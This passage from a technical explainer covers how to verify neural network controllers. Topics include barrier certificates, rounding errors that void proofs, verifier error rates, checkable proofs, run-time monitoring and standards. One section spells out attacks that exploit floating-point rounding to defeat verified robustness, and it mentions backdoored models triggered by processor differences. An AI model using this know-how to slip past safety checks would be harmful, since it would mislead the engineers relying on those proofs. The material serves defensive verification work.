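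Engineers can test this assumption by comparing the controller's actions on real and generated images from the same position. They could then widen the set of actions in step 3 by the largest difference they find. The proof would cover errors up to that size, but images outside the sample could produce larger ones. The proof would still not cover an attack with a printed patch, because the generator has never produced an image with a patch in it.

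### Proving safety without following trajectories

Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time, such as the 5 seconds of the cruise-control task. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time. It is a function B of the plant's state with these properties:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step.

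The system starts where B is at most 0 and cannot leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the car in its lane with a sensor error of up to 0.2 metres, B = |x| − 1 works if the car is unsafe when it is more than 1 metre from the centre. Whenever |x| is at most 1, the next |x| is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. This single check proves that the car stays within 1 metre forever, without carrying sets from step to step or accumulating over-approximation.

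A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at its target. It is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. In the lane example without sensor error, V = |x| works because it halves at each step. With the error, |x| is certain to fall only while it is above 0.2, so the car is sure to approach the 20-centimetre band around the centre but may not settle at the centre.

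For complicated plants, nobody can guess such a function, so researchers train a neural network to act as one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* discusses these learned certificates as a separate field. Training does not guarantee that the conditions hold everywhere, so a verifier has to prove them.

Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks that pose this problem. One, called cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables and combines the certificate, the controller and the plant's equations in a single network. The verifier must prove the second and third conditions over the whole range of states. This range is much larger than the box around one input, so more neurons are likely to be unstable. However, the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

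In the other benchmark, the task is to prove that a Lyapunov function decreases for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. To avoid trigonometric functions, its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to this network, and extending it to the quadrotor would require a bound on the difference between the two.

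## Whether a proof holds for the deployed system

A verifier treats a network as a function on real numbers, but a car runs it as a program that rounds intermediate results. The verifier is also a program and may contain bugs. Either problem can make a claimed proof invalid for the network running in the car.

### Rounding in the program that runs

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Around 10 million, the numbers this format can represent are 1 apart, so adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 gives 10,000,000 again. Adding another 0.4 also changes nothing, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding their sum gives 10,000,001. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on a developer's workstation and in a car.

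These errors are usually tiny, but a network's weights can make them large. Take the braking network, add 10 million inside its first neuron and subtract it again at the end:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10,000,000) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 10,000,000.4

With exact arithmetic, this network gives the same output as the original whenever the two readings add up to at least 0. Around the input (0.5, 0.5) with epsilon = 0.27, the smallest y is 0.06, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic correctly proves that the car brakes. At (0.24, 0.24), which is inside that box, the exact output is 0.08. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the first neuron outputs 10,000,000 and the final constant also rounds to 10,000,000, so y is 0 and the car does not brake.

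Rounding can also break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, z/(1 + |z|), never decreases as z rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. This matters for rules such as "the predicted lifetime must not fall when this reading rises". The same paper tests general software verifiers, which analyse a network's code instead of its formula. The code is closer to what the car runs, but earlier attempts to use such tools on networks had mixed results.

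### Inputs and networks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use rounding to defeat a verified claim without touching the network. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and their networks classified digits and small colour photographs. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove it robust. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make the proof fail.
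2. Use the verifier to find the point in the box where the margin is smallest. This margin is positive but extremely small.
3. Make random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels near that point, staying inside the box, until rounding pushes the margin below 0.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing a convolution, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image in the box that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had verified the box as safe. They found such images in half of the 64 cases that used the Winograd method, which is fast but introduces more rounding error.

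The attackers chose images that the verifier would only just certify, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. The attack was less effective against looser verifiers. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too pessimistic to certify such narrow margins.

That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose input never rises above 0 in exact arithmetic but reaches exactly 0 at one point in the box. CROWN proved that the neuron always stays off, but rounding switched it on, and the label changed under all five ways of computing the convolution. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also designed networks whose real robustness differs from the computed figure, but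 they exploited rounding inside the verifier's solver.

A carmaker that buys a network from a supplier faces this second kind of attacker. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes models with hidden behaviour triggered by small numerical differences between processors, so the attacker does not have to alter the input. A buyer who tests such a model on one processor may learn little about how it behaves on another.

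Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much the designer's intentions matter. The certifier under test had itself been formally verified and computed in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic could not be at fault. It certifies an input if

margin > L × r

where r is the largest permitted change in straight-line (L2) distance, and L limits how fast the margin can fall as the input moves. With a margin of 0.9, an L of 2 and an r of 0.3, the input passes with 0.3 to spare.

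On ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only when r was at most about 0.000002, far too small to matter. At the usual values of r, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the braking example. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a permitted change that altered the label. Similar changes to two other classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The true counts could be higher, since the search could have missed some.

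Rounding is therefore a small risk for a network that a carmaker trains itself and a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

### Including rounding in the proof

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger box than necessary does not guarantee that the proof holds under rounding, because a network can amplify its rounding errors by any factor. Increasing L does not help either, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

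Murray's solution is to bound the rounding error separately:

margin − L × r − E > 0

E is the most that rounding can change the comparison between the original input and any other input within distance r. The method calculates E layer by layer from the size of the weights and of the values passing through them. If a network has huge constants, E is also huge, and the check does not issue a certificate. The check rejected every false certificate Murray had found and certified nothing on the three manipulated networks.

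The cost for ordinary networks depends on the task:

| Dataset | Certified accuracy, rounding ignored | Certified accuracy, rounding included | After extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing images | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Particle physics data | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

*The extra measurements come from running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives a tighter value of E.*

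The photographs are worst affected because each has 3,072 input values and the permitted change is small compared with the whole image. Rounding errors grow with the size of the values in the network, but the permitted change does not. With 16-bit numbers, which save time and memory, the method certified nothing on any dataset.

Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop but covers only fully connected networks. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that does the checking is unverified. The guarantee also assumes that the network's software rounds every operation in the standard way. TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit results with 0, so Murray had to run the networks with different software.

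Few other tools account for rounding. Murray compared the new method with ERAN, the only other publicly available verifier known to account for it in networks of this size. ERAN's GPU version for 32-bit networks certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on a CPU. PyRAT competed on a machine without a GPU in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, but used a GPU in 2026.

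Another option is to design the network so that rounding cannot occur. Integer additions give the same result in any order, provided the numbers stay within range, so a verifier can describe an integer network exactly. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach and mention networks whose weights are only +1 or −1. They add that there is relatively little research on the robust training and verification of such networks.

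### Checking claimed counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to tell which of two verifiers is right when they disagree. At (1, 1), the original braking network is robust for every epsilon below 0.8. Suppose the competition sets epsilon to 0.79999. One tool correctly proves the property. Another returns the point (0.19991, 0.19991) as a counterexample. At that point y is −0.00018 and the car does not brake, but the point lies 0.0001 outside the box. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so both answers could count as correct.

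Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly inside the permitted set. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software, and the counterexample is valid only if the output violates the property being checked, with no tolerance. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use its answer to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

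These rules make the results reproducible, but the reference program also rounds its results. An input very close to the boundary could pass on the organisers' computer and fail elsewhere. For a car, the relevant reference would be its own software and processor.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Ladner and colleagues list the answers they marked as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample in the regular track:

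| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools had none. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer blames its errors on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A false counterexample wastes an engineer's time but is easy to detect by running the network on it. A false proof is far more dangerous because an engineer may rely on it. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error, so NeuralSAT's 94 errors may not all be false proofs.

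The totals may also be too low, because the organisers generally miss a false proof if no other tool refutes it. One recorded error in more than 3,000 answers is good evidence that the winner is reliable on problems like these, but it does not give an error rate for problems that other tools cannot solve.

Benchmarks with known answers give a better test. SAT ReLU contains 100 logic puzzles, and their designer knew in advance which ones have a solution. *SoundnessBench* uses more ordinary networks with planted counterexamples, so if a verifier claims a proof for a box that contains one, the claim must be false. It exposed bugs in alpha,beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, so the winner has known errors beyond the one recorded in 2026.

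A verifier can also test its own bounds. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values in each layer with the bounds it has calculated. If it has bounded a neuron between 0.8 and 1.2 and a sample gives 0.7, the bound must be wrong. This check needs little computation, but it can miss bugs that the samples don't expose.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Instead of trusting a large verifier, an engineer could ask it to write down its reasoning and have a much smaller program check each step. Take the original braking network with epsilon = 0.5 around (1, 1). A written proof that the car always brakes needs two cases:

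- If x1 ≥ x2, then y = 2·x2 − 0.4. Doubling the known inequality x2 ≥ 0.5 gives y ≥ 0.6.
- If x1 ≤ x2, then y = x1 + x2 − 0.4. Adding x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5 gives y ≥ 0.6.

The checker has to confirm that the cases cover the whole box, that each formula matches the network, and that the sums are right. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers. Whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with multipliers of at least 0 gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. A verifier can therefore supply one list of multipliers for each case. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier cannot make it accept a false proof.

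The drawback is that these proofs can be large. A search that splits a problem into a million cases has to record a small proof for each one, and the verifier must keep information that it would otherwise discard. Ladner and colleagues cite 2022 work by Katz's group and 2026 work by NeuralSAT's developers on producing such proofs. They describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now the tools' claims of robustness come without them.

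A fully checked proof applies only to the network as the checker describes it. If that description uses exact arithmetic, the proof removes the need to trust the verifier but does not cover rounding errors in the car. For example, Murray's false certificates came from a certifier that had been formally proved correct for exact arithmetic.

### Checking robustness while the system runs

To cover new inputs, a run-time check verifies the box around each one as it arrives. If verification fails, the system switches to a fallback, such as another sensor, a simpler controller or a request for the driver to take over.

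This works even if an attacker has already changed the input. Suppose the camera should have recorded image A, but an attacker changed each pixel by at most epsilon, producing image B. Then A lies in the box around B. If the check proves that every image in that box gets the same label, the attack has not changed the label, although the label may still be wrong.

Time is the first obstacle. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds cannot wait for a verifier that needs two minutes. Murray's check is fast enough for the small networks it handles, but fast checks use loose bounds and reject some inputs that are in fact robust. One proposal combines three tools in a cascade:

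1. A fast, sound check tries to prove robustness. If it succeeds, the system uses the network's output.
2. If it fails, a gradient attack looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the system uses the fallback.
3. If the attack also fails, an exact verifier decides.

Tests of this cascade used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and 11,819 records from a driving simulator. A network used the simulator records, which included eye movement and heart rate, to predict how alert the driver was:

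| Input and permitted L2 change | Proved by the fast check | Counterexample from the attack | Left for the exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 92.1% | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Digits, 1.58 | 45.0% | 49.5% | 5.5% |
| Driver alertness, 0.05 | 54.4% | 35.8% | 9.9% |
| Driver alertness, 0.15 | 42.2% | 45.7% | 12.1% |

The first two steps settled most cases, so the average verification time was much lower than when running the exact verifier every time. But a low average is not enough for a controller with a deadline. If 10% of inputs need a slow proof, the system has to use the fallback for those inputs while it waits.

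The exact verifier also removed few alarms. It found a counterexample in nearly every case it settled, and proved robustness for only about two of the driver records and none of the digits. The alarms therefore came mainly from fragile networks rather than loose bounds, so a better verifier would not remove them.

No attacker was present in these tests, so to the driver almost all the alarms were false. With the smaller limit, the alertness system would have used its fallback for 46% of inputs. At ten inputs a second, even the best result, an alarm on 7.9% of digits, would mean an alarm every 1.3 seconds on average, which would make a fallback that stops the car useless.

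A system can instead monitor the physical state and override the network only when danger is close. The car in the earlier examples needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and it covers 2 metres in a control period of 0.1 seconds. A monitor could let the network drive while the gap to a stationary obstacle is more than 27 metres, then brake fully. This allows harmless errors and needs no proof about the network. ASTM F3269, a 2021 standard, defines this kind of architecture, called run-time assurance.

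The monitor still needs the true distance. If it uses the same camera as the network, one attack can fool both, so it should have a separate sensor such as radar. The backup controller must also be able to reach a safe state from wherever it takes over. For example, full braking protects a car from a stationary obstacle ahead but not from a lorry close behind.

### What standards and law ask for

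Aviation has gone furthest in considering formal proofs. In April 2023, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and Collins Aerospace published a technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. According to Collins's description of its lifetime-prediction benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, certification authorities expect evidence that a network has no unintended functions, and assessing its robustness is a crucial part of that evidence. The report explores formal methods as a way to provide this evidence, but as a technical report, it does not oblige manufacturers to use them. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aircraft products that use machine learning.

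ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, sets out how to choose and apply formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI systems in road vehicles throughout their development and use. It calls for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. A robustness proof can be part of that evidence, but the document does not generally require one.

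Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but does not mention formal proofs. A developer could try to meet this requirement with testing, detection, a fallback or a proof.

The Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply Article 15 directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation, but EU lawmakers can add similar requirements to that legislation. Article 15 does apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, so it can cover a neural network that helps protect a power grid.
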